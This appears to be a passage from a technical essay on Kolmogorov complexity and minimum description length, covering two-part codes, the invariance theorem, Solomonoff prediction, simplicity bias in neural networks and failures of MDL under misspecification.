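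The deficiency of $x$ in the current set, plus $K(x)$, is at most the current total, up to a small error. For the four-to-one string, the total is about 7,226 bits whether or not the order of its digits has a pattern. If the order has no pattern, $K(x)$ is about 7,200 and the fit is nearly perfect. If a 200-bit program generates the digits, the deficiency is around 7,000.

One could instead search directly for the set with the smallest estimated deficiency. Vereshchagin and Vitányi advise against this because it gives no guarantee before the search settles. A set's estimated deficiency can only rise as shorter descriptions of $x$ turn up, so a set that looks excellent now may turn out to fit very badly.

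Even if we knew $K(x)$, no algorithm could find the minimal sufficient statistic of $x$, exactly or approximately. However, Andrei Muchnik showed that if we also know the complexity of that statistic, and the curve drops steeply at that complexity, we can compute the whole curve to a good approximation.

### Shorter codes that fit worse

In practice, a search for the shortest code usually has to stop before it converges. Adriaans and Vitányi show in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that a shorter code found along the way does not always come with a better hypothesis. They compare the search to a jigsaw puzzle. Sorting the pieces by color helps, because pieces of similar color often fit together. Sorting them by shape also creates order, but it is no use at the start and has to be undone later.

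The trouble comes from wasteful descriptions of the hypothesis. The program $p$ that a search has found for $S$ may be longer than the shortest one, and we can call the excess $w = |p| - K(S)$ the waste. The previous section split the excess length of a two-part description into the randomness deficiency and the bits of the hypothesis that are absent from the data. Adding the waste gives, up to logarithmic terms,

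$$|p| + \log_2|S| = K(x) + d(x\mid S) + K(S\mid x) + w.$$

$K(x)$ is the same for every hypothesis. $K(S\mid x)$ is negligible if a simple search algorithm found $S$, because we can recover $S$ by rerunning the algorithm on $x$ and counting to the right candidate. The total code length therefore falls whenever the sum of deficiency $d$ and waste $w$ falls. A new hypothesis with 1,000 bits less waste and 500 bits more deficiency shortens the code by 500 bits but fits the data worse.

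Adriaans and Vitányi give an example from grammar inference, in which the data are a sample of strings from an unknown language. The hypothesis is a finite automaton, a device that reads a string one digit at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. The second part of the code specifies which of the accepted strings are in the sample.

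Suppose the strings have ten digits. There are 1,024 of them, and 512 have an even number of 1s. The sample contains 256 of these 512, which are either the first 256 in dictionary order (the regular sample) or 256 chosen at random (the random sample). Their formulas give roughly these results in bits:

| Strings accepted | Code length | Deficiency, regular sample | Deficiency, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
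| All 1,024 | 830 | 830 | 320 |
| Only the sample, stored string by string | over 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All 512 with an even number of 1s | 520 | 510 | 0 |

If a search moves from the stored sample to the automaton that checks for an even number of 1s, the code becomes more than 9,000 bits shorter. The fit remains perfect for the random sample. For the regular sample, the deficiency rises from 0 to about 510 bits, because the first 256 strings in dictionary order are a very unusual selection from the 512. The stored regular sample was a perfect hypothesis, but its code spelled out hundreds of states that a short program could have generated.

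The strings in the regular sample are exactly those that start with 0 and have an even number of 1s. A longer search could find a four-state automaton that checks both conditions, which would bring the code down to about 34 bits and the deficiency back to 0.

Adriaans and Vitányi also prove that the fit always improves if the new code is shorter than the old one by more than the old code's waste plus a small margin. Removing waste can't account for a saving that large, so the deficiency must have fallen. For a single string of 10,000 digits, the margin is about 133 bits, and the deficiency then falls by at least 66. In the table, moving from the first automaton to the third meets this condition. The descriptions of both automata are too short to contain much waste, and the fit improves for both samples.

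The condition is usually impossible to check, because the waste depends on $K(S)$. Krimp accepts an itemset whenever the total gets shorter, but there is no such guarantee for its intermediate steps. Still, Adriaans and Vitányi cite considerable evidence that learning automata by compression works on some real data, and they conclude that special properties of the languages or data must be responsible.

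### What a compressor can show

People often estimate a file's complexity with a general-purpose compressor such as gzip. The compressed file and the decompression program together are a full description, so their combined length is an upper bound on $K(x)$. How close the bound is depends on which regularities the compressor can encode. In effect, gzip's model class covers repetition, which it encodes by replacing repeated passages with pointers to earlier ones, and unequal frequencies, which it encodes by giving frequent symbols shorter codewords.

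A text file with a million decimal digits of π, stored at 8 bits per digit, takes up 8 million bits. Passages in it repeat about as often as they would by chance, so the pointers are of little use. The ten digits are about equally common, so the best set of codewords has six of three bits and four of four bits, an average of 3.4 bits per digit. A compressor of this kind can therefore reduce the file to roughly 3.4 million bits.

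That large saving comes entirely from the text format, which has room for 256 different characters, while the file uses only ten. The same digits in random order would shrink by about as much. If we store π in binary instead, with eight binary digits to each byte, there are no unused characters, and the compressed file will probably be slightly larger than the original. Yet a program of a few thousand bits can print all the digits.

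If a file shrinks, it has a regularity, though perhaps only one in its format. If it doesn't shrink, we can rule out only the regularities that the compressor would have used to shorten it. For example, the NML code for biased coins shortens a 10,000-digit binary string only if one digit appears at least 5,156 times. If the string doesn't shrink, each digit makes up between about 48.4% and 51.6% of it, but the digits could be in any order, including 01 repeated 5,000 times.

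So failing to compress a file doesn't show that it is random, or that its complexity is close to its length. Trying more compressors rules out more kinds of regularity, but most would fail to compress the digits of π or the output of a good pseudorandom number generator.

In work with Rudi Cilibrasi on measuring the similarity of files, Vitányi explicitly assumed that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs like π, and that their regularities are mainly ones that a good compressor finds. The use of compressors relies on this assumption, under which the compressed length is not much greater than the complexity. The assumption may well be reasonable for many natural files, but we can't use the compressor to test it.

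Another approach estimates the complexity of very short strings from how often small Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, print them. It relies on a theorem by Levin that links a string's complexity to the probability that it is printed, up to a constant. Vitányi objects that this constant is probably far more than 100 bits, while the complexities in the experiments are below about 20 bits.

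He also describes a 2014 result by Peter Bloem and colleagues that makes its assumption explicit. If the data come from a source in a specified model class, their complexity has a computable estimate, and the probability that the estimate is wrong by more than $k$ bits falls exponentially with $k$. Bloem and colleagues did not work out concrete model classes in which the estimate could be used.

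## How much depends on the choice of language and model class?

To measure description length, one must choose how to write the data as symbols and which descriptions to allow. If any program may serve as a description, the second choice is that of a programming language, or equivalently of a universal machine, a computer that can run every program. In practical MDL, it is the choice of a model class. The language can matter a great deal for short strings but matters less for long ones, while the model class can matter at any length.

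### Translating between languages

The invariance theorem compares the values of $K(x)$ in two universal languages, and its constant is the length of a compiler. Grünwald and Vitányi sketch the proof with LISP and Java. Suppose someone writes a compiler for Java in LISP, and it is $c$ bits long. If $p$ is the shortest Java program that prints $x$, the compiler followed by $p$ is a LISP program that prints $x$, so

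$$K_{\text{LISP}}(x) \le K_{\text{Java}}(x) + c.$$

A LISP compiler written in Java gives the inequality in the other direction.

The proof works only if the compiler can read the other language's programs unchanged. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a universal machine that requires its input as a row of 1s, with the number n written as n 1s. A 20-bit input can become a million 1s, and no constant bounds the difference in length for all inputs.

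Suppose that translating between two languages takes 300 bits in either direction. For the four-to-one string of 10,000 digits, the biased-coin description is 2,774 bits shorter than a plain list. Most of that saving would remain even if a change of language made the first description 300 bits longer and the second 300 bits shorter. A string of only 200 digits with the same proportion of 1s is more sensitive to the choice. With the biased-coin code, its digits take 144 bits and the parameter another 4, so the saving is 52 bits. If setting up that code takes 300 extra bits in the new language, listing the digits is shorter. Strings with this proportion of 1s have to be about 1,100 digits long before the saving reaches 300 bits.

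Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that the theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer, and that stating one string's complexity on its own is not very meaningful. Kolmogorov was more hopeful in a 1965 passage quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), where he supposed that estimates from "reasonable" languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That would be close enough to estimate the complexity of *War and Peace* for most purposes, but not that of a 200-digit string.

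### Languages that suit odd hypotheses

The theorem puts no limit on the constant. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to tailor a language to a chosen string. For example, we can define a language in which the program 0 prints our coin-toss string, and 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. In this language the coin-toss string has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit. An interpreter for this language written in an ordinary one must contain the whole string, so the constant is about 10,000 bits. The theorem still holds, but a constant that large makes it useless for this string. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any sequence, some machine makes its complexity minimal.

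Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices therefore matters. If we fix two languages and then let a string grow, the difference between its complexities per digit in the two languages shrinks to zero, but if we fix the string first and then pick the languages, the difference can be anything. The counting argument gives some protection against an arbitrary choice of language, because it holds in every language. To give a random-looking string a short description, the designer of the language would almost certainly have to know the string already.

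A language can also be odd even if nobody tailored it to the data. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about induction. Suppose we have examined 1,000 emeralds and all were green. Call an emerald grue if it is one of these 1,000 and green, or any other emerald and blue. Call it bleen if it is one of the 1,000 and blue, or any other and green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit the observations, so the two-part rule favors whichever is shorter to state. In English that is the first, because the definition of grue includes the point at which the color changes, and stating a number around 1,000 takes at least about 10 bits. But in a language with grue and bleen as its basic words, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter, because saying that all emeralds are green requires saying that they are grue up to number 1,000 and bleen after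 that.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point with programs. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. On a universal machine with different basic operations, the second program can be shorter, and someone using that machine to make predictions would then expect a 1 after seeing ten 0s.

No language can give every switching point a short description. By Kraft's inequality, at most 1,024 of them can have codewords of 10 bits or fewer, and the rest need longer ones. If emerald number 1,001 turns out to be green, the hypothesis that all are grue is refuted, and a later switch may well have a long description even in the odd language. But until that emerald is observed, any reason description length gives to expect it to be green depends on the choice of language.

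### The search for a natural machine

An obvious remedy would be to exclude unnatural languages, but we would need a way to identify them. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. The tailored language above fits this description because an ordinary machine needs 10,000 bits to emulate it, whereas it needs only one bit to emulate the ordinary machine.

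Müller imagines universal computers emulating one another at random. Random bits fed to a computer will sometimes form a program that makes it emulate another computer, which then receives random bits too. Computers that are easy to emulate should come up more often. If the frequencies settled into a stationary distribution, each computer would have a weight that nobody had to choose. Müller proved that no such distribution exists on the set of all computers. He thinks the reason for this failure suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. Restricting the process to a subclass of computers may remove part of the dependence, but someone still has to choose the subclass.

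Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, observe that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines as its input. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding scheme is natural than that a machine is, but they still list the choice among the field's outstanding problems. Sterkenburg objects that any argument for a particular machine looks suspiciously like an argument for an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a method do well on some kinds of data and badly on others.

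### Model classes and representations

No invariance theorem holds for restricted model classes, so the gap between their code lengths can grow with the data. The repeating string takes 8,120 bits to encode with a Markov chain of order 0 and 53 with one of order 3. If it continued to a million digits, it would take about 811,000 bits with order 0 and 80 with order 3. Grünwald and Vitányi accept that a measure of information based on restricted descriptions "can make no claims to objectivity or absoluteness".

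People who agree on the full collection of hypotheses still have to decide how to divide it. In Grünwald's example, we want to find the best Markov chain of any order, including its parameters, and we have to arrange the chains in nested classes from simple to complex. A chain of order 1 has two parameters, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1. The usual simpler class inside it is order 0, in which the two probabilities are equal. But we could just as well use the chains in which a 0 is as likely to follow a 0 as a 1 is to follow a 1. These "repeat chains" also have one parameter, the probability that a digit matches the one before it.

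Suppose that half the digits of a string are 1s, and that 60% of its digits match the previous one, after 0s and 1s alike. With each parameter priced at $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, the description lengths are roughly these:

| Class | Parameters | 100 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 1 | 103.3 | 1,005.0 |
| Repeat chains | 1 | 100.4 | 975.9 |
| Order 1 | 2 | 103.7 | 980.9 |

With 100 digits, someone who uses the normal nesting narrowly prefers order 0 to order 1 and gives the next digit even odds. Someone who uses the other nesting selects a repeat chain and predicts with 60% confidence that the next digit will match the last. With 1,000 digits, both make the same prediction.

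Grünwald grants that both nestings may be equally justified, but replies that every method of selecting a model together with its parameters has this freedom, including cross-validation and Akaike's criterion. The only alternative is to treat all hypotheses alike and choose the best fit, which leads to extreme overfitting. He also considers this freedom far milder than a free choice of codes for individual hypotheses. If there are finitely many classes, each with finite NML complexity, he sees nothing arbitrary left, because rewriting the parameters in another form doesn't change the code lengths. This is a fair defense of MDL against its rivals, though two careful users can still reach different conclusions from the same 100 digits.

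We can also use data to choose among many classes. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) consider someone who tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best. With probability above 99%, that model's error rate on new data of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples. The risk of overfitting is small because it takes only 27 bits to identify one of 100 million models. But this method can choose only from models that somebody has thought of.

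Changing how the data are represented can have the same effect as changing the model class. Suppose that for each digit of the string in the table, we record only whether it differs from the one before. This loses only the first digit, and it turns a repeat chain into a series of biased coin flips. Someone who starts from this record can find the pattern without using Markov chains. If any program can serve as a description, the change makes little difference because a short program can reverse it, but a restricted model class may contain nothing that can.

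Neth notes that predictions about the real world face the same problem, because there are many ways to write the state of the stock market as a binary sequence. Some records also permanently discard information. If we recorded only the number of 1s in the repeating string, no choice of description language would let us recover the repetition.

### Does successful prediction justify a preference for simplicity?

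Solomonoff's theory of prediction seems to offer a way around these choices. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal machine $U$. The probability that its output begins with the string $x$ is

$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-|\rho|},$$

where the sum covers every program $\rho$ that makes the output begin with $x$, without counting extensions of the same program. To predict the next digit, we compare $\lambda_U(x0)$ with $\lambda_U(x1)$. Short programs contribute most to the sum, so this method favors continuations that keep the string compressible. If the digits come from any computable source, random or not, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

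Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs an argument suggested in many writings on the subject. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors are biased toward simplicity and are reliable, so a preference for simplicity generally leads to the truth. This would justify Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

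Sterkenburg's objection relies on a theorem that the same predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures of all effective sources, with a computable positive weight for each. A source is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. As with any mixture code, a source with weight $w$ can encode a string in at most $\log_2(1/w)$ fewer bits than the mixture, however long the string.

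This bound explains why the predictors are reliable, and it holds whichever sources have the large weights. The method works because it includes every effective source. The argument for Occam's razor then amounts only to the claim that a predictor designed for effective sources succeeds if the source is effective. Simplicity does play some role, because the weights can't add up to more than 1, so nearly all of the infinitely many sources must have tiny weights. But the theory doesn't determine which sources those should be.

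Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so no predictor we can run is guaranteed to succeed on all of them. We build the sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Encoding the sequence with that predictor then takes at least one bit per digit, although a program generates the whole sequence.

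Neth uses this result to argue that supporters of Solomonoff's theory cannot rely on two of their common replies at once. The first is that the choice of machine doesn't matter, because predictors based on different machines almost surely converge as the data grow. The second is that we can approximate the predictors even though we can't compute them. But two computable approximations can fail on different sequences, and may then disagree forever.

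Sterkenburg says that his critique doesn't directly bear on MDL, which measures the complexity of model classes and doesn't depend on effectiveness. Grünwald argues for simplicity differently, treating Occam's razor as a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Preferring simple models when data are scarce can be clever even if the source is very complex, because a small sample can't show which of many complex models is best.

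Grünwald and Vitányi add that the proofs of convergence depend on measuring complexity with a prefix code. If the measure doesn't correspond to any prefix code, the two-part rule can keep choosing overly complex hypotheses no matter how much data there is. This is a reason to rank hypotheses by some prefix code, but many different codes qualify.

Sterkenburg has since defended a version of Occam's razor himself. In 2025 he described an argument from statistical learning theory that makes no assumption about "the true or best hypothesis being simple". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this passage and objects that "simplicity" is still vague and that its relevance to decisions is obscure.

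### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems set a similar limit on all methods of learning from examples. David Wolpert showed in 1996 that if we average over every possible way of assigning two labels, each method gets exactly half of the unseen examples right. For example, exactly two strings of 10,001 digits begin with 2,500 repetitions of 0001, and they end in different digits. If all strings are equally likely, either digit is equally likely to come next, despite the repetition. Similarly, no code is shorter than a plain list of the digits on average over all strings. Choosing a language or model class therefore means assuming that some strings occur more often than others.

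Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that fits the two-part code. Suppose a data set has random labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of bits that any classifier $p$ saves in encoding them is at most

$$K(p) + 2\log_2 K(p) + \log_2(1/\delta) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. On random labels, then, a classifier can't save many more bits than it takes to describe the classifier itself.

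One paper argues that the choice of language and model class matters little in practice, because real data are nothing like random labels. It reports using trained neural networks to compress the labels of several tables and two collections of photographs. Even counting the description of the network, most of the compressed versions were far shorter than a plain list of the labels.

They also argue that neural networks, like real data, are biased toward low complexity. In one experiment, they generated number sequences from formulas that combined addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position $i$. The formula $(2+i)\times i$, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The language model GPT-3 gave each sequence a probability that fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences a higher probability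 than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 might have learned its preference for simple sequences from its training text, so the researchers also generated sequences of ten binary symbols with untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Simple sequences again came up exponentially more often. In another test, they arranged the columns of ordinary tables as pixels and trained image-recognition networks on the resulting images. The networks still predicted the labels well, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure.

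These experiments are good evidence that one bias can suit many kinds of data. But the researchers measured complexity in small languages of their own choosing, and a preference for short formulas or repetition differs from a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity in general. For example, the binary digits of π would count as complex in the language of repeated blocks, even though a short program can generate them.

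A similar dispute concerns *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2023). Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and looked at which true-or-false functions it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could shorten were more likely to appear, roughly in line with the compressed length. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's theory, though they say its connection with Occam's razor is not yet philosophically settled. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees no use in treating the compressor as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. In his view, the network has one particular inductive bias, and researchers should find out which data that bias suits.

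The link between simplicity and probability is weaker outside universal machines. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies processes that a limited machine can carry out. A simpler output is often more likely than a complex one, but the reverse is not rare. In one test on a finite-state machine, predictions based on complexity were only 63% accurate.

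Later work on neural networks supports the idea of a shared bias for some tasks but not for others. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) studied networks on a partly synthetic benchmark. As the training data increased, the networks moved from relying on simple features to relying on complex ones, along the same path as the best two-part codes.

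*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tests whether neural networks would work better with a bias other than their usual preference for simple functions. It builds on findings that this preference comes from the ReLU, a widely used activation function that replaces negative values inside the network with zero. The researchers used an algorithm to learn a new activation function for each task. For image recognition, the best functions it found were nearly identical to the standard ones. Functions that favored more complex solutions did better on some tabular data, regression problems and algorithmic tasks.

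## Does the shortest description find regularities that are true or that last?

A description can be short because the data reflect a lasting feature of their source, or because of something peculiar to the sample. The easiest case to analyze is one that Rissanen thought unrealistic, in which the source is itself one of the hypotheses. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1991 that the two-part rule then leads to the truth under fairly mild conditions. As Grünwald and Roos describe the result, the code must give short enough codewords to the source or to hypotheses close to it, and for some number $\eta$ below 1 the codeword lengths must satisfy

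$$\sum_H 2^{-\eta L(H)} < \infty.$$

With $\eta = 1$, the condition would follow from Kraft's inequality. It is slightly stricter, but any prefix code meets it if we double the length of every codeword. When the condition holds, the selected hypothesis gets arbitrarily close to the source as independent observations accumulate. Grünwald adds that in many situations no method has a better worst-case rate of convergence.

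To see why this works, suppose the source $P^*$ has a codeword of $L^*$ bits. A rival $H$ can win only if it encodes the data in at least $L(H) - L^*$ fewer bits than $P^*$ does. The no-hypercompression inequality limits the probability of that to $2^{-(L(H)-L^*)}$, but this limit doesn't improve with more data. A better one comes from the square root of the ratio $P_H(D)/P^*(D)$. For a single observation, the average of this square root is

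$$\rho = \sum_x \sqrt{P^*(x)\,P_H(x)},$$

which is below 1 unless the two distributions are identical. For $n$ independent observations the average is $\rho^n$. A positive quantity can't often be much larger than its average, so the probability that $H$ wins is at most

$$\rho^n\, 2^{-(L(H)-L^*)/2}.$$

If the source is a fair coin and the rival is a coin with $\theta = 0.6$, $\rho$ is 0.995. With codewords of equal length, the limit is 0.6 after 100 tosses, 1 in 160 after 1,000, and $2^{-73}$ after 10,000. There may be infinitely many rivals, so we have to add up their chances. The condition on codeword lengths, here with $\eta = 1/2$, keeps the total finite. The total for all rivals beyond any given distance from the source shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

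Grünwald and Nishant Mehta weakened the condition considerably in 2019, but their version still requires $\eta$ to be below 1. Grünwald and Roos find this ironic, since $\eta = 1$ would fit the MDL idea better.

### Errors on new data

A second guarantee, often called the Occam bound, holds even if every hypothesis is wrong. It concerns classifiers, which are rules that assign a label to each example. Suppose we fix a prefix code for classifiers and then draw $n$ labeled examples independently from any source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ that makes no mistakes on these examples has an error rate on new ones of at most

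$$\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. We allow each classifier $h$ a share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ of the total risk of being misled. By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ equal to the share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

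With 10,000 examples and $\delta$ at 1%, a flawless classifier that takes 100 bits to describe has an error rate of at most 0.7%. For one that takes 1,000 bits, the limit is 7%. A classifier that simply stores all 10,000 labels needs at least 10,000 bits, and the limit of 69% is then worse than guessing between two labels. If a classifier does make mistakes on the sample, a similar argument shows that its error rate on new data exceeds its rate on the sample by at most

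$$\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the 100-bit classifier this is 6 percentage points.

The bound holds for every code fixed in advance, even one that gives grue a shorter codeword than green. Only a few classifiers can have short codewords, so if one of them does well on the sample, its success is unlikely to be a fluke. The short codeword itself doesn't make the classifier accurate. Grünwald and Roos describe a newer family of such results, the PAC-Bayesian bounds, which researchers have also applied to neural networks.

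### Simple hypotheses and a complex world

In the 1990s Geoffrey Webb and Pedro Domingos, two machine learning researchers, criticized the assumption that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Webb asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Others have read their criticism as an objection to MDL, because the two-part rule gives simple hypotheses an advantage before anyone looks at the data.

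Grünwald again replies that preferring simple hypotheses when data are scarce is a strategy, not a claim about the world. In his example, we use polynomials to learn the law $y = e^x + Z$, where $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and $Z$ is noise. No polynomial equals $e^x$, so every hypothesis is false, but a polynomial of high enough degree approximates it as closely as we like. MDL selects higher degrees as the sample grows, and with high probability the largest gap between the selected polynomial and $e^x$ shrinks to zero.

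We can estimate how fast the degree rises. Suppose that the values of $x$ are spread evenly, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each coefficient costs $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits. The last column below gives the approximate sample size at which each degree starts to give a shorter description than the degree below it:

| Degree | Mean squared distance from $e^x$ | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
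| 1 | 0.026 | a few |
| 2 | 0.00072 | 210 |
| 3 | 0.000011 | 13,400 |
| 4 | 0.00000011 | 1.3 million |

With 100 points, MDL usually selects a straight line. The line is false, but its predictions are off by about 0.16 on average (the square root of 0.026), which is small compared with the noise.

Grünwald argues that a model class that is too simple does less harm than one that is too rich. If the class is too simple, its best-fitting hypothesis is still likely to be nearly the best predictor in the class, and its fit to the sample shows roughly how well it will predict. If the class is too rich for the sample, its best-fitting hypothesis may predict badly even when the class contains the truth. He notes that every successful method he knows for handling models of arbitrary complexity is biased toward simpler ones when data are scarce.

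This answers the charge of naivety, but it means we can't claim that the selected hypothesis is true. In the example, MDL never finds the regularity that generates the data, only better and better substitutes.

### Fair coin tosses and high-order Markov chains

Some MDL codes never converge on the true model, even when it is very simple and belongs to the model class. Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields proved this in 2000 for estimating the order of a Markov chain with no upper limit on the order. Both the NML code and the Bayesian mixture code fail in this way when the data come from a fair coin. Grünwald calls this a surprising exception to the good behavior of refined MDL.

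The mixture code with Jeffreys' prior predicts each digit from the digits that followed the same run earlier in the string. When a run occurs for the first time, the code has no earlier cases to use, so it gives both digits a probability of one half and the next digit takes 1 bit. A chain of order 30 has more than a billion possible runs of 30 digits, and the chance that any of them occurs twice in a record of 10,000 fair tosses is about 2%. If no run repeats, every digit takes 1 bit and the total is 10,000 bits.

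That is the ideal length for a fair coin. The order-0 code is about 6 bits longer on average because it treats the coin's bias as unknown and has to estimate it. Ignoring the bits needed to state the order, the chain with a billion parameters therefore gives the shorter description. It still does with those bits included once $n$ is large enough, because the order-0 code's excess grows like $\tfrac12\log_2 n$, while the required order grows only like $\log n$ and the bits needed to state it grow more slowly still.

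The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids this failure because it applies the full penalty for every parameter, even those the data provide no information about. Csiszár and Shields proved that BIC eventually finds the correct order, even with no upper limit on the orders considered. The failure also depends on the coin being fair. If 1s came up a fifth of the time, the order-30 code would still use about 1 bit per digit, while the order-0 code would need only 0.72.

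Someone who used the order-30 code to predict fair tosses would correctly give each side a probability of one half, but would wrongly report that each toss depends on the previous thirty.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Rissanen wanted MDL to make sense even when no hypothesis is true, but some of its worst failures occur in that case, called misspecification.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example of how a large difference in code length can be weak evidence when every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the only hypotheses are coins with $\theta = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0.8$, but the source is a fair coin, so both are equally wrong. The difference in code length, in bits, is twice the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s, and after 10,000 tosses it exceeds 200 bits about a third of the time. Anyone who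 took such a difference literally as evidence would be practically certain of one hypothesis, although the other is just as good.

If the source has $\theta = 0.6$, the 0.8 coin is the better hypothesis, but after 50 tosses the 0.2 coin still ties or wins about one time in ten. If the source were the 0.8 coin, this would happen less than one time in ten thousand. With only two hypotheses, the better one soon beats the other, but when there are a great many bad hypotheses, the chance that at least one of them beats the best is much larger.

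Grünwald and John Langford proved this in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*. They constructed a classification problem with an infinite list of models, one of which had the shortest expected code length and gave the best predictions. Yet both MDL and Bayesian inference keep ranking a worse model above it, however much data arrives. The worse model that ranks first keeps changing, because each one does well by chance only for a while before another overtakes it. Grünwald and Roos describe the models in the proof as quite artificial.

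Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behavior in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. The task was to predict $y$ from up to 50 inputs, of which only the first four mattered:

$$y = 0.1\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) + \text{noise}.$$

They compared two sources. In one, the noise always had a variance of 1/40, as the models assumed. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each point was easy or hard. Easy points had all inputs and $y$ equal to 0, while hard points had noise with a variance of 1/20. Both sources had the same average noise variance and the same best hypothesis, which used the four relevant inputs with their correct coefficients. The models' only false assumption about the second source was that the noise is equally strong everywhere.

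Standard Bayesian inference did very well on the first source, but on the second it favored models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 data points, the average squared error of its predictions was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 available inputs than with 50. These simulations suggest, but do not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. BIC, Akaike's criterion and cross-validation also had severe problems with these data. Grünwald and Roos report that Rianne de Heide later found the same problem in some real data sets.

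Surprisingly, the easy points cause the problem, even though they lie exactly where the best hypothesis predicts. The explanation involves the code based on the Bayesian mixture. In one run, after about 90 points, this code was more than 43 bits shorter than the code for the best single hypothesis, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. If the model and prior had been right, the chance of this would have been less than one in ten trillion.

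They trace the saving to the easy points in a version of the experiment with a single input $x$ and polynomials of degree up to 50. The true curve is flat, and half the points, the easy ones, lie at $x = 0$, $y = 0$. The best single hypothesis is a flat line with the same moderate noise everywhere, so it wastes bits at $x = 0$, where there is no noise. The mixture of complicated curves predicts a value near 0 there with high confidence, so it encodes the easy points in very few bits. Its curves are wrong elsewhere, but it loses fewer bits on the hard points than it saves on the easy ones.

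This short code is possible because the data contain a regularity, which is that the noise vanishes at one place. No single hypothesis in the class can express that regularity, but a mixture can approximate it using curves whose bends correspond to nothing in the source. The mixture is therefore a good choice for encoding the data or predicting them with the smallest log loss, but a bad one for learning how $y$ depends on $x$.

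### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, before updating. In terms of a two-part code, one then minimizes

$$L(H) + \eta\,L(D\mid H).$$

With $\eta = 0.4$, for example, each extra bit in the hypothesis has to save 2.5 bits in the encoded data. Their version is for Bayesian mixtures, but Grünwald and Roos think the later work with Mehta suggests it should work for MDL methods in general.

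The proof for two-part codes shows why a lower rate can help. It relied on the fact that the ratio $P_H(D)/P^*(D)$ is at most 1 on average if $P^*$ is the source. Under misspecification, we have to replace $P^*$ by the best available hypothesis, and the average can then exceed 1. With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins and a source with $\theta = 0.6$, the average ratio per toss is

$$0.6\times\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.4\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.75.$$

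If we raise the ratio to the power $\eta$ before averaging, the average is below 1 for every positive $\eta$ under about 0.29. A form of the no-hypercompression inequality then holds again.

The right value of $\eta$ depends on the unknown source, and ordinary Bayesian updating can't find it. Grünwald and van Ommen propose an algorithm, SafeBayes, that tries a range of values and goes through the data in order for each one. At every step, it calculates how many bits each hypothesis would need to encode the next observation, then averages these numbers using the current probabilities of the hypotheses as weights. A mixture can predict better than its members, but that doesn't lower this average. The algorithm picks the $\eta$ for which the averages add up to the smallest total. In the polynomial experiment with 100 points, it chose about 0.4. In the main experiments, it did nearly as well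 as standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as many points on the second source as on the first, which is reasonable because half the points from the second source carry hardly any information.

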